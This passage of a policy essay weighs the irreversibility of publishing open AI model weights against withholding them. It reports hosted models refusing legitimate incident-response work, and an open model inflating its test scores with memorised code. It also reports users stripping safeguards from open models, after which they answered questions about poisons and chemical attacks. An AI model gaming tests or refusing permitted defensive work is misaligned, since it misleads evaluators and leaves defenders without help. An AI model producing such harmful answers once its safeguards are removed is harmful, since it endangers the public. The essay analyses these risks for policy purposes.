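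Copies of an open model can outlast its safeguards, because users can remove them. In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, reported tests on altered versions of open models. The newspaper removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes, using a free tool and no specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused, such as one about the lethal dose of a poison. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack in a crowded space and wrote code for stealing credit card details.

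The tool's creator told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total, and that he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, as published in The Irish Times' reprint of the article, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Google did not dispute the general problem and called it a known technical challenge for all open models. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, said that removing safeguards used to require an informed and persistent person but had become much easier for the average person.

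The tests show that the default safeguards on these models are weak protection against anyone who wants to remove them. The tests are less informative about harm, because a model that answers a dangerous question may answer it wrongly, and toxicologists publish lethal doses of poisons in ordinary reference works. Estimating the marginal risk would require a comparison with a search engine, and the newspaper reported none.

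Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The developers of the original models can no longer prevent this use.

The loss of monitoring also affects the fourth premise. Casper and colleagues observe that researchers find it hard to track where open models go, who uses them and with what results. With no central record of use, people may be slow to learn even of harms already under way. In the example above, a provider who noticed the harm only after half of it had occurred would lose 50 rather than 25, and a developer who had published the weights might notice even later.

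### Safeguards designed to survive release

A developer may still be able to control what published weights contain, even if it cannot control what people do with them. Researchers are working on several methods that would make a model less dangerous even if someone is determined to misuse it.

The simplest safeguard is to filter the training data. A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage, in which it processes trillions of words of text, and that knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Developers can leave out the documents that would teach a model about, say, weaponising viruses. A user who removes the model's refusals will then get little information about that subject from it.

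The results of filtering training data, which Casper and colleagues review, are mixed so far. Two teams found that filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological risk. One of them, O'Brien and colleagues, used a filter that needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, although it also discarded many harmless documents. Wallace and colleagues found one version of filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss, so the details of the method may matter a good deal. Developers rarely publish how much data they filtered or how much computing power they used to do it, which makes the successes and failures difficult to compare.

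Filtering seems to work best when developers remove an entire scientific or engineering domain. It seems to work badly for narrow scientific topics and for simple tendencies, such as toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. One plausible reason is that a few examples are enough to teach a model to comply, whereas restoring a missing science requires teaching the model that science. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can separate closely intertwined abilities, such as offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity. A developer who removed everything useful to an intruder would probably also remove most of what a maintainer needs.

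A filter can also fail in less obvious ways. Language models can sometimes infer general knowledge from scattered pieces, so a dangerous ability might emerge from documents that each looked harmless. A user can supply a missing document with the question, and a capable model may be able to use it. Developers may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and they may then have to start again. Ethayarajh worries that a model trained without dangerous material may be too "naive" to recognise when somebody is using it maliciously.

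Another approach is tamper-resistant training, in which the developer trains the model to make harmful behaviour or knowledge harder to restore through later fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues write that a user can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that the practical aim is to make this sufficiently onerous.

That may be a reasonable aim. If restoring a dangerous ability took as much work as building it into another model from scratch, the release would add little risk. But a developer can find out how much work it takes only by having skilled people attack the model before release, and Casper and colleagues consider such tests necessary. Testing the model only as published would give little evidence of what it could do a week later, after other people had modified it.

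Modular training would confine knowledge of a dangerous subject to a separable part of the model. The developer could delete that part before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for vetted users under hosted access. A single training run would produce both versions, and virologists could keep using a tool that amateurs should not have. The method depends on the dangerous knowledge staying in its own part, which may be hard to achieve where offensive and defensive skills draw on the same understanding, as in cybersecurity. The published part would also be vulnerable to the same fine-tuning attacks as any other open model.

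All three methods have a weakness that follows from the first premise. If someone finds an easy way around a safeguard in published weights, the developer cannot repair the copies already in use. A developer who relies on built-in safeguards is therefore betting at release that nobody will ever find such a method. By contrast, Anthropic answered the Amazon report with a new classifier in under three weeks, and the change applied to every user of Fable 5.

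### How long does a published model stay dangerous?

The danger from a published model can fade even if copies of it last indefinitely. Opponents of restriction can argue that the danger is limited by the cost of running a large model, the arrival of better models, and fixes for the weaknesses the model could exploit.

Cost is a real obstacle to running the largest models. Solaiman and colleagues, who distinguish between releasing a model and making it accessible, estimate the hardware that two open models from 2024 require. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters, would need at least eight specialised processors, costing about $200,000, and DeepSeek v3 would need about $256,000 worth. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, plus the 20% of extra memory that Solaiman and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb, it would occupy about 3.4 terabytes. It would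 therefore need 24 of the processors that they priced at $32,000 each, or nearly $770,000 worth before servers and electricity. Storing the parameters at half the precision would halve that cost, perhaps with some loss of quality.

Few amateurs have that kind of money, but intelligence services and some criminal groups do. Users who cannot buy the hardware can often rent it. The rental company may then be able to cut off a customer, so some of the control that the developer gave up passes to the owners of data centres. Smaller versions of a model lower the hardware barrier further. Developers can distil open models as well as hosted ones, and Solaiman and colleagues mention a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 that performs relatively well and runs on a personal computer.

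Cost also limits some kinds of misuse much more than others. An attacker who wants to search thousands of programs for flaws has to pay to run the model for a long time. Someone who wants instructions for making a weapon, and some help when an experiment goes wrong, needs only a few hours of use.

The second limit is obsolescence. A model that leads the field today will look ordinary in a year or two, and its marginal risk falls as other tools come to offer the same abilities. But the world may be no safer, because the old model may only account for a smaller share of the danger. Obsolescence helps when defenders use newer models to guard against anything the old one can do. An old model's abilities may also grow after release, leaving the developer's tests out of date, because people can improve it with methods that nobody had when it was tested, such as fine-tuning on worked examples of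 step-by-step reasoning.

In cybersecurity, repair is the strongest of the three limits. Once maintainers have fixed a flaw and users have installed the update, an attacker gains nothing from a model that can find it, however many copies of the model exist. The danger from a given model therefore declines as people fix the flaws it can find. The decline will be slow for equipment that seldom receives updates, such as old industrial controllers, and programmers keep writing new software with new flaws. But each repair lasts, and the trend favours the defender. If cost, obsolescence and repair together halved the loss in the example to 50, waiting would be right only if the chance of learning the truth were better than even.

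None of these limits helps much against a design for a dangerous pathogen. Someone who obtains the design does not need the model again, so it doesn't matter if the model is expensive to run or if a better one appears a month later. The design can circulate as an ordinary document. Vaccinating people also takes far longer than repairing software. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, applies his two meanings of irreversibility to avian flu, among other problems, and an epidemic that began with an AI tool would be irreversible in both senses.

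Even hosted access offers little protection here once a single user has the answer. The provider can withdraw the model the same evening, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but the loss in the example is still 100. Safeguards against this kind of harm have to work before the model gives its first dangerous answer, however the developer releases it.

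## Whom does withholding a tool delay?

A developer who withholds a model can still release it later, but withholding prevents harm only while attackers can't get a comparable capability another way, such as through a rival's model, theft or independent development. If a rival publishes an equally dangerous model next month, attackers will have the capability whether or not the developer releases its own.

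This changes the numbers in the example. Let s be the probability that somebody else releases an equivalent tool while the developer waits, and suppose the developer is certain to learn the truth. If nobody else releases, waiting is worth 24, as before. If somebody does, the public gains 30 from a benign tool or loses 100 from a harmful one, whatever the developer has learned, and misses the early benefit of 5. That outcome is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 4. On average, waiting is therefore worth 24 − 20s. Releasing now is still worth 9, so it is better than waiting when s is above 0.75.

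If the truth emerges only with probability q, waiting is worth 4 + 20q(1 − s), which is more than 9 when q(1 − s) is above 0.25. A longer delay usually raises both q and s. If three months of testing gave a q of 0.4 and an s of 0.2, waiting would be worth 10.4. If a year gave a q of 0.9 and an s of 0.8, waiting would be worth 7.6. A developer can therefore be right to wait three months but not a year.

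These sums assume that a harmful tool does as much damage if a rival releases it later as it would if released now. It may do less if defenders prepare in the meantime. Suppose a rival is certain to release the tool, so that s is 1, but preparation cuts the loss from 100 to 70. Waiting is then worth 24 − 14 = 10, still slightly better than releasing now. "Somebody else will release it anyway" is therefore a strong reply to the irreversibility argument if nobody would use the delay, but it is weaker if maintainers would use the time to repair software.

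The size of s also depends on what developers believe about each other. If two developers each put s at 0.8, both will release at once, and the result will be worth 9 instead of the 24 they could have had if both had waited. Makers of substitutes do sometimes hold back. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai, the Chinese firm behind the GLM 5.2 model that Hugging Face used, delayed publishing the weights of the next version, GLM 5.3, while it completed safety work, a delay of only weeks.

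### Marginal risk

The expected harm from releasing the tool is 20, but the release adds all of that harm only if nobody else would have supplied the tool. Kapoor and colleagues recommend measuring marginal risk, which is the harm the release adds. In the example, the marginal risk is 20(1 − s), where s is the share of the expected harm that would occur without the release. If s is 0.6, the marginal risk is 8.

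Their method has six steps, listed in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening. An analyst first specifies the threat, for example criminals who use a model to find flaws in hospital software. The analyst then works out how much of this criminals can already do without open models, and how well existing defences stop them. Next, the analyst gathers evidence of what published weights would add and assesses how hard it would be to defend against the addition. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions.

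Kapoor and colleagues think one reason earlier researchers disagreed so sharply is that they had studied different parts of this sequence. One researcher might show that a model writes convincing fraudulent emails while another shows that mail filters stop most of them, and both could be right.

Marginal risk also changes with time. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, because it could build working attacks on software without human help. Five months later, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found strong abilities of the same kind in GLM 5.3, which anyone can download. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and has an interest in the comparison. If they are right, publishing a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add much less risk now than it would have in April.

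A single figure for marginal risk can also hide large differences, such as the one between an intelligence service that has its own model and a volunteer maintainer who has none.

### Three groups of actors

Commey builds a mathematical model around these differences. A laboratory already has a dual-use tool, and a planner who cares about everyone's welfare chooses among four release policies, from controlled access to open weights with minimal restrictions. The choice affects three groups:

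- sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, who can go after substitutes when they cannot get the tool itself;
- opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is public and cheap;
- distributed defenders, meaning the many separate maintainers and organisations that protect software.

Under controlled access, the sophisticated adversaries and the defenders each find a substitute at some random time. Commey assumes that a group's chance of finding one soon doesn't depend on how long it has already looked. This chance is expressed as a yearly rate, λ, and the average wait is 1/λ years. In the baseline case, the adversaries' rate is 0.95, an average wait of about 1.05 years, and the defenders' rate is 0.70, an average wait of about 1.43 years. Each group's rate is the sum of the rates for several routes to a substitute. For example, if theft had a rate of 0.30 and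 foreign releases had a rate of 0.65, the combined rate would be 0.95.

Commey then calculates how much access each group has over time, weighting early access more heavily than late access. With a discount rate ρ (rho), a restricted group gets a fraction λ/(λ + ρ) of the access that immediate release would give it. At the baseline discount rate of 0.35 a year, the adversaries get 73% and the defenders 67%. The fraction rises with λ, so restriction gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

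That condition implies less than it may appear to. Restriction takes access away from both groups, and under the baseline the defenders lose only a little more. The rates are also averages, so with these numbers the defenders would still find a substitute first about 42% of the time.

### How much does release add for each group?

Policymakers may care more about who can do what at a particular date. After t years of restriction, the probability that a group still has no substitute is e^(−λt). Release would have given the group the tool at the start, so the capability it adds by that date is

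added capability = q·e^(−λt),

where q is the tool's usefulness to the group. (This q is unrelated to the chance of learning in the release example.) If the tool is equally useful to both groups, release adds more for whichever group is slower to find substitutes.

One of Commey's cases counts against the usual argument for openness. In it, defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at only 0.2, and the tool has a usefulness of 1 for both. After a year, release has added 0.82 to the adversaries' capability and 0.22 to the defenders', or 3.7 times as much for the adversaries. In another case, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 2 a year and defenders at 0.5, but the tool is five times as useful to adversaries. Release then adds 0.68 for the adversaries and 0.61 for the defenders. Anyone who argues that restriction mainly hurts defenders therefore has to show both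 that defenders find substitutes more slowly and that the tool isn't much more useful to adversaries.

Whom release favours also depends on the date. In the baseline, the tool is slightly more useful to adversaries (1.10 against 0.95). The formula then implies that release adds more for adversaries during roughly the first seven months and more for defenders after that. Two people who accept all of Commey's inputs could therefore still disagree about whom release favours if one is thinking about the next few months and the other about the next few years.

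### When release overtakes control

In a simplified version of the model, harm is proportional to the attackers' capability. Commey proves that open release then compares better with controlled access the faster sophisticated adversaries find substitutes, because control prevents less of the harm they do. Let θ (theta) be how much worse release would be than control if these adversaries could never find a substitute, as a fraction of all the harm they would do with immediate access. Release becomes the better policy when their rate exceeds

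λ* = ρθ/(1 − θ).

The threshold of 0.75 for s comes from similar reasoning. If nobody else releases, releasing now is worth 15 less than waiting with full learning, and the expected harm is 20, so the threshold is 15/20. If θ were 0.75 and the discount rate 0.35, λ* would be 1.05 a year, an average wait of just over eleven months. Sophisticated adversaries, at their baseline rate of 0.95, would be slightly too slow to make release the better policy. The comparison is rough because the example has no separate defenders.

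A threshold does not always exist. If opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses are very large, θ is 1 or more, and control is better no matter how quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. If the benefits of access are large enough, θ is zero or negative, and release is better even if these adversaries never find one.

Commey also considers a hostile state that already has an adequate substitute for the tool. Withholding the tool then doesn't change what the state can do, but it may deprive defenders of something useful. Control is still the better policy if preventing opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses is worth more than the lost protection and other benefits.

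The model assigns each policy a one-time irreversible loss on top of its yearly harms and benefits. The baseline values are 0.38 for open weights with safeguards, 0.52 for open weights with minimal restrictions, and zero for controlled access. But Commey points out that controlled access can also bring permanent losses, for example if someone compromises the provider, if a political faction captures it, or if many services that depend on it fail together. The sensitivity tests therefore raise this loss to as much as 0.65, or 0.90 in the test with the widest ranges.

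However, the model leaves out learning. The planner commits to a policy at the start and never revises it, so being able to respond to new evidence has no value in the model. Fisher and Hanemann's notional tax on irreversible acts would have to be part of the loss from release, but Commey uses that term only for expected losses from copies that persist. The results therefore bear on the reply that others will supply the capability anyway, but don't test the claim that waiting is worthwhile because of what people may learn.

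### Which policy did best?

Commey compared the four policies using a fuller version of the model, in which a large gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionate damage. In the baseline case, the 1.72-year defender-first window did slightly better than open weights with safeguards. Commey then varied thirteen inputs together, testing 2,048 combinations spread across their ranges, and repeated the test with narrower and wider ranges.

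| Policy | Welfare in the baseline case | Best policy, main ranges | Best policy, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights with default safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Supporters of openness could point out that, for more than four-fifths of the combinations in the main ranges, the best policy ended in published weights. Supporters of the irreversibility argument could reply that they want restriction only for now. The two policies that begin with restriction were best 49.6% of the time, compared with 50.4% for the two that release immediately.

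Neither side should rely much on these percentages, because they count combinations of assumptions and do not give the probability that a policy is right. They also depend heavily on the ranges, with controlled access winning 7.7% of the time under narrow ranges and 32.3% under wide ones. Many results were also close. The defender-first window led by less than 0.01 in 118 of its 642 wins.

In this exercise, the case for controlled access depended more on how harmful opportunistic misuse was than on how quickly sophisticated adversaries found substitutes. Within the main ranges, controlled access won 2.5% of the time when opportunistic misuse was least harmful and 38.2% when it was most harmful. It won 25.3% of the time when sophisticated adversaries were slowest to find substitutes and 12.9% when they were fastest. The benefits of open access also had a large effect, with controlled access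 winning 31.5% of the time when they were smallest and 6.5% when they were largest.

Commey chose the model's inputs to illustrate how the effects compete and did not estimate them from data. Nobody has measured how long sophisticated attackers or ordinary defenders take to find an adequate substitute, or how often providers' safeguards block legitimate defensive work. The model is still useful for showing which facts would settle the disagreement.

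### How far behind are open models?

The best available evidence on substitutes is how long open models take to match closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimates on its *Open-weight models* page that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average in October 2025 and by four months in May 2026. It measures the gap with an index that combines results from many benchmarks. In May the gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

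The gap seems to be somewhat longer for cyberattacks, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM 5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack without help, it got about as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it used fewer networks than tasks and the networks had no active defenders. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave an estimate for GLM 5.3.

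| Measurement | What it covers | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The October estimate uses a different set of tests from AISI's, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

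A short lag can still leave a large gap in ability when the leading models improve quickly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed with AISI that GLM 5.2 matched the cyber abilities of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from four months earlier, but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3 beat GLM 5.2 in joint testing by the two institutes but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder.

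AISI cautioned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview had made in April. GLM 5.3, an open model, has since come close on at least one test. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's trials GLM 5.3 built a complete attack on part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. The security company Irregular found that GLM 5.3 could complete 3 of 13 simulated attack scenarios, the best result it had recorded for an open model.

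Such scores may overstate what a model can do with unfamiliar software. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and had GLM 5.3 search for them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful searches Irregular reviewed. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so it is hard to tell whether memorisation makes the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is.

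If these lags continue, a developer who plans to withhold a cyber tool for a year should expect an open equivalent within that year. In that case s would probably be above 0.75, though it would probably be well below 0.75 for a delay of two or three months. AISI concludes from the same figures that defenders have a short time to prepare before today's best closed abilities become available without the same safeguards.

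The lags do not show whether attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do. A public release reaches both groups on the same day, but Commey rules this out by treating their search times as independent. If both groups waited four to seven months for the next open model, each would find substitutes at a rate of roughly 1.7 to 3 a year. Restriction would then delay them equally, and by less than Commey's baseline assumes.

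Unequal delay would have to come from something else, such as theft, hardware or rules. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running Kimi K3, which rules out most small organisations on either side unless they rent. Other models need not be expensive to run. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Legal rules are more likely to affect the two sides differently. An American ban on the business use of Chinese open models, which Dario Amodei opposed, would make law-abiding defenders wait longer for a substitute but would not delay foreign intelligence services.

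### Hugging Face's use of an open model

Hugging Face's response to the attack of July 2026 is a rare documented case of a defender turning to a substitute. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company wanted AI agents to review more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions, reconstruct the sequence of events, and separate real damage from decoys. This meant sending large amounts of real attack code to hosted models, whose guardrails hindered the work. The company instead used GLM 5.2 on its own machines, which helped it do in hours what would usually have taken days. The attacker's data and the stolen credentials also never left Hugging Face's systems.

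Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus, like Fable, refused much of the work. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had begun its reconstruction with open models before the two companies' teams made contact.

Hugging Face didn't have to wait for a substitute, because Z.ai had already published GLM 5.2. The model was several months behind the leading closed models but good enough for reading logs. A substitute therefore only has to be good enough for the job at hand, whether a defender or an attacker is using it. But Hugging Face had engineers and computing power that a volunteer maintainer would lack, so its experience is weak evidence of how fast most defenders could do the same.

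Opus and Fable were already on the market, so the problem was more the guardrails on hosted models than the lack of published weights. A provider that could verify incident responders quickly might have solved it without releasing any weights. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised defenders to have a tested model ready on their own machines. Commey adds that nobody ran a matched comparison, so we can't tell from this case how much GLM 5.2 contributed. OpenAI's investigation identified an internal research model with reduced safeguards as the main driver of the attack, so keeping that model from the public did not protect Hugging Face.

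### Attackers with no other route

Opportunistic attackers do not steal weights or train their own models. Their rate of finding substitutes, λ, is close to zero, so e^(−λt) stays close to 1, and release gives them almost the full usefulness of the tool. They may therefore gain more from a release than either of the other groups. An attack can also require little money. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM 5.3 could carry out a serious attack on Firefox users for about $1,000 in computing costs.

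The possibility that a foreign intelligence service will steal a model is therefore a poor reason to publish it. Suppose that half of the loss of 100 in the example comes from states that are certain to get a substitute, and half from opportunistic attackers who are not. If the developer waits and learns the truth, it can still prevent the loss from the opportunistic attackers. Waiting is worth 24 − 0.2 × 50 = 14, and release is worth 9. Release becomes the better choice only if states account for more than three-quarters of the loss.

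When a substitute is public, opportunistic attackers get it as well. Now that Z.ai has published GLM 5.3, withholding an equally capable model keeps little from them. The case for withholding now applies only to models that can do clearly more than the best open one.

Default safeguards may still stop some casual misuse, and safeguarded open weights succeed in Commey's results partly because of this deterrence. The main ranges assume that safeguards deter 30% to 85% of opportunistic misuse, which looks optimistic for current open models. The Financial Times removed the safeguards from one in under ten minutes, and attackers without that skill can download a copy that somebody else has altered. GLM 5.3 refused none of the tasks in Irregular's tests. In this respect it resembles the policy of minimal restrictions, which won least often.

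Supporters of openness reply that wide access also multiplies defenders. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. In reply, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, who considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Commey's results give some support to Papadatos. When he added a delay between getting a model and using it effectively, immediate release with safeguards beat the defender-first window only if defenders put the model to work sooner than sophisticated adversaries did. A hospital that needs months to change its systems would probably not manage that.

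## What does restriction cost that later relaxation does not restore?

The second premise of the irreversibility argument is that whoever restricts a tool can relax the restriction later. But people may suffer losses in the meantime that relaxing it does not undo. If those losses are large, withholding a tool and releasing it are both partly irreversible, and withholding no longer obviously keeps more options open.

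In the numerical example, a developer who waits gives up a benefit of 5, which we can take to be the ordinary gains users miss during the delay, such as time saved at work. The later benefit of 30 then arrives in full. Let c be the expected value of any further loss that waiting causes and a later release does not repair. If the developer is certain to learn the truth, waiting is worth 24 − c and releasing now is worth 9, so releasing now is better when c is above 15.

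When the developer may learn nothing by waiting, a smaller c is enough to make waiting the worse choice. Waiting is then worth 4 + 20q − c on average, where q is the chance of learning the truth, so it is the better choice only if q exceeds (5 + c)/20.

| Lasting cost of waiting, c | Chance of learning above which waiting is better |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.75 |
| 15 or more | None |

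If a rival might release the tool, an even smaller lasting loss (c) is enough to make release better than waiting. With three months of testing, a q of 0.4 and a 0.2 chance of a rival release, waiting was worth 10.4, and a lasting loss of 1.5 would make release better.

The size of the later benefits affects the decision only if delay destroys some of them rather than just postponing them. If learning is certain and the later benefit is 30, release is better only if delay destroys more than 62.5% of it. If the later benefit is 300, that threshold falls to 6.25%. People who expect enormous benefits from AI therefore have a strong reply to the irreversibility argument if they can show that delay would destroy even a small share of those benefits.

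### Benefits postponed and benefits lost

An accountant who gets a useful tool a year late works more slowly for that year and then catches up to where she would have been, but other losses from restriction last longer.

The clearest irreversible losses are deaths. If chemists have to wait for an AI tool that would help them find a drug six months sooner, some patients will die because of the delay. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) calls the gains that regulation prevents "opportunity benefits", and his most familiar example is the "drug lag". A government that requires long testing of new medicines protects some patients from bad drugs but keeps good drugs from others while the testing continues.

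Sunstein also describes a less direct way that regulation could cause deaths. Richer people tend to be healthier, so an expensive rule may lead to deaths by reducing incomes. Estimates range from one death for every $7 million of regulatory cost to one for every $50 million. He considers a proposed American limit on arsenic in drinking water that would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. At the $7 million figure, the expense alone could cause nearly 30 deaths. Sunstein does not endorse any of these estimates, and researchers dispute the mechanism behind them, so they are a weak basis for putting a number on c.

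In cybersecurity, the loss from restricting a tool depends on whether maintainers or attackers get it first. Maintainers who get it first can repair flaws before anyone exploits them. If a restriction keeps the tool from maintainers until attackers find a substitute, the attackers may copy patients' records or destroy a company's only backups, and releasing the tool later will not undo that. The harm from waiting may therefore stay close to zero for months and then rise suddenly.

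A restriction can also tie users to a few suppliers. While open models are unavailable, a hospital may build its software around one company's hosted service, train its staff to use it, and store its data in that company's formats. Possible competitors may close or never start. When the restriction ends, the hospital can switch in principle, but it may not think the change worth the expense. (Any power the suppliers gain over their customers is a further problem.)

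Opponents of restriction often add that somebody else will release the capability anyway, but that claim partly conflicts with this reply. If a rival publishes an equivalent tool next month, chemists and maintainers will get it as well as attackers, so c will be small. Both arguments are at full strength only when the substitute reaches attackers but not law-abiding users. That could happen if criminals steal a model's weights, or if the law forbids businesses to use a foreign model.

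### Pindyck's two irreversibilities

Environmental economists have studied a similar conflict. If a government orders power stations to install filters and the pollution turns out to be harmless, nobody can recover the cost of the filters. This sunk cost is a reason to postpone the order. But pollution may also do permanent damage. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) calls preventing that damage a "sunk benefit", which is a reason to act at once. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both effects.

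Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, shows how they interact in a model where a government can adopt a policy now or decide in ten years. Polluters emit 300,000 tons a year until it acts, and 2% of the accumulated pollution disappears naturally each year. Each accumulated ton now does $20 of damage a year, but in ten years that figure will change permanently to either $10 or $30, with equal probability. The policy would end all emissions at an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion. Pindyck discounts future costs and benefits at 4% a year.

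Acting now would prevent $2.5 billion in damage, for a net gain of $0.5 billion, so ordinary analysis would recommend the policy. But a government that waits can skip the policy if the damage turns out to be low. Waiting saves an expected $1.330 billion in policy costs and adds an expected $1.243 billion in damage, so it is better than acting now by $87 million.

A small change in the assumptions reverses this result. If only 1% of the pollution disappears each year, the damage is harder to undo, and acting now is better by $162 million.

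Pindyck then supposes that the government can reverse the policy after ten years and recover part of its cost. If it can recover 90%, acting now is worth $98 million more than waiting. The two options are worth the same if it can recover about 75%.

In the case of AI, the policy corresponds to a restriction, the pollution to dangerous copies in circulation, and the rate at which pollution disappears to how quickly a released model becomes less dangerous. The recoverable share of the policy's cost corresponds to the share of their losses that people get back when the restriction ends. The 75% depends on Pindyck's figures and isn't an estimate for AI. But his model does show that it's not enough for a government to be able to lift a restriction, because lifting it also has to restore much of what people lost.

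A believable end date for a restriction can reduce c, because people who expect the restriction to end make fewer commitments they can't undo. Pindyck notes that firms which think a policy may be reversed put off some of the investments it requires, so they lose less money if it is. A hospital that expects a restriction to end in three months has little reason to sign a five-year contract with an approved supplier.

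The comparison is imperfect because pollution builds up slowly. A ten-year delay in Pindyck's model adds only ten years of emissions, whereas a developer who publishes an AI model's weights gives up control of them in a day. Pindyck's model fits a government deciding when to restrict a long series of releases better than it fits a developer deciding whether to make one.

It also helps explain why the two sides look at different possibilities. Suppose the future damage per ton will be $0 or $40, instead of $10 or $30. The average is the same, but the advantage of waiting rises from $87 million to $506 million. Only the low figure matters, because the government would regret the policy only if the damage turned out to be low. In the release example, the developer would regret publishing only if the tool turned out to be harmful, so the value of waiting comes from that case. Greater uncertainty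 can therefore strengthen the case for postponing either a restriction or a release.

A government can also take partial action. In another version of the model, each further cut in emissions costs more than the last. When the first ton costs $4,000 to eliminate, waiting is better by $68 million, but when it costs $1,000, an immediate partial cut is better by $76 million. A few weeks of testing before release may likewise sacrifice little, even if a long ban would sacrifice too much.

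Economists have not found a general rule for whether permanent environmental damage or sunk policy costs matter more. Charles Kolstad, whose work Pindyck reviews, found that when a pollutant is permanent and the policy has no sunk costs, faster learning justifies lower emissions at first. Once part of the policy's cost is sunk, faster learning can justify either lower or higher initial emissions. Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, report that earlier studies that considered both irreversibilities generally favoured weaker controls. Their own calibrated model instead shows that ignoring irreversibility may lead a society to pollute too much, though the answer depended on how expensive the policy was.

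Sunstein likewise writes that regulators often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". For example, a country that burns less coal to limit climate change may rely more on nuclear power, which carries irreversible risks of its own.

### Export-grade encryption

For much of the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, partly so that its intelligence agencies could read foreign communications. American companies could generally sell software abroad only if its encryption was weak. Exported web browsers usually used 40-bit secret keys, which they exchanged with websites using a 512-bit public key. Engineers wrote these "export-grade" ciphers into the standards for secure web connections, alongside the strong ones Americans could use. In January 2000 the Commerce Department relaxed the rules enough for companies to sell strong encryption to most foreign customers.

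More than a quarter of secure web servers still supported the weak ciphers in March 2015, when researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK that exploited them. An attacker on the same network as a user could alter the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The website would then send a 512-bit key, which many browsers accepted because of a bug. The attacker could break the key within hours, using about $100 of rented computing power.

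Two months later David Adrian and colleagues disclosed Logjam, a similar attack on a different method of exchanging keys. They reported in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015) that after a week of preparatory computation they could break a connection in about a minute, and that they could do this for 7% of the secure sites among the million most popular. The attacks worked against Americans too, although the controls had applied only to exports.

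The case shows that a restriction can still do damage fifteen years after a government relaxes it. But the export controls, besides withholding a tool, led companies to build a weaker version and put it into systems that everybody used. They therefore resemble a rule that lets developers publish only deliberately weakened models more closely than a rule that delays publication. A hospital that connected a weakened model to its records might still be using it long after better ones became legal.

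The damage was also reversible, because any operator could have switched off the weak ciphers after 2000, and browser makers blocked them soon after the researchers announced the attacks. Nobody can switch off every copy of a published model. The researchers showed what an attacker could do, but we can't infer from that how much harm real attackers had done, so this case gives us no figure for c.

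### Golden Rice

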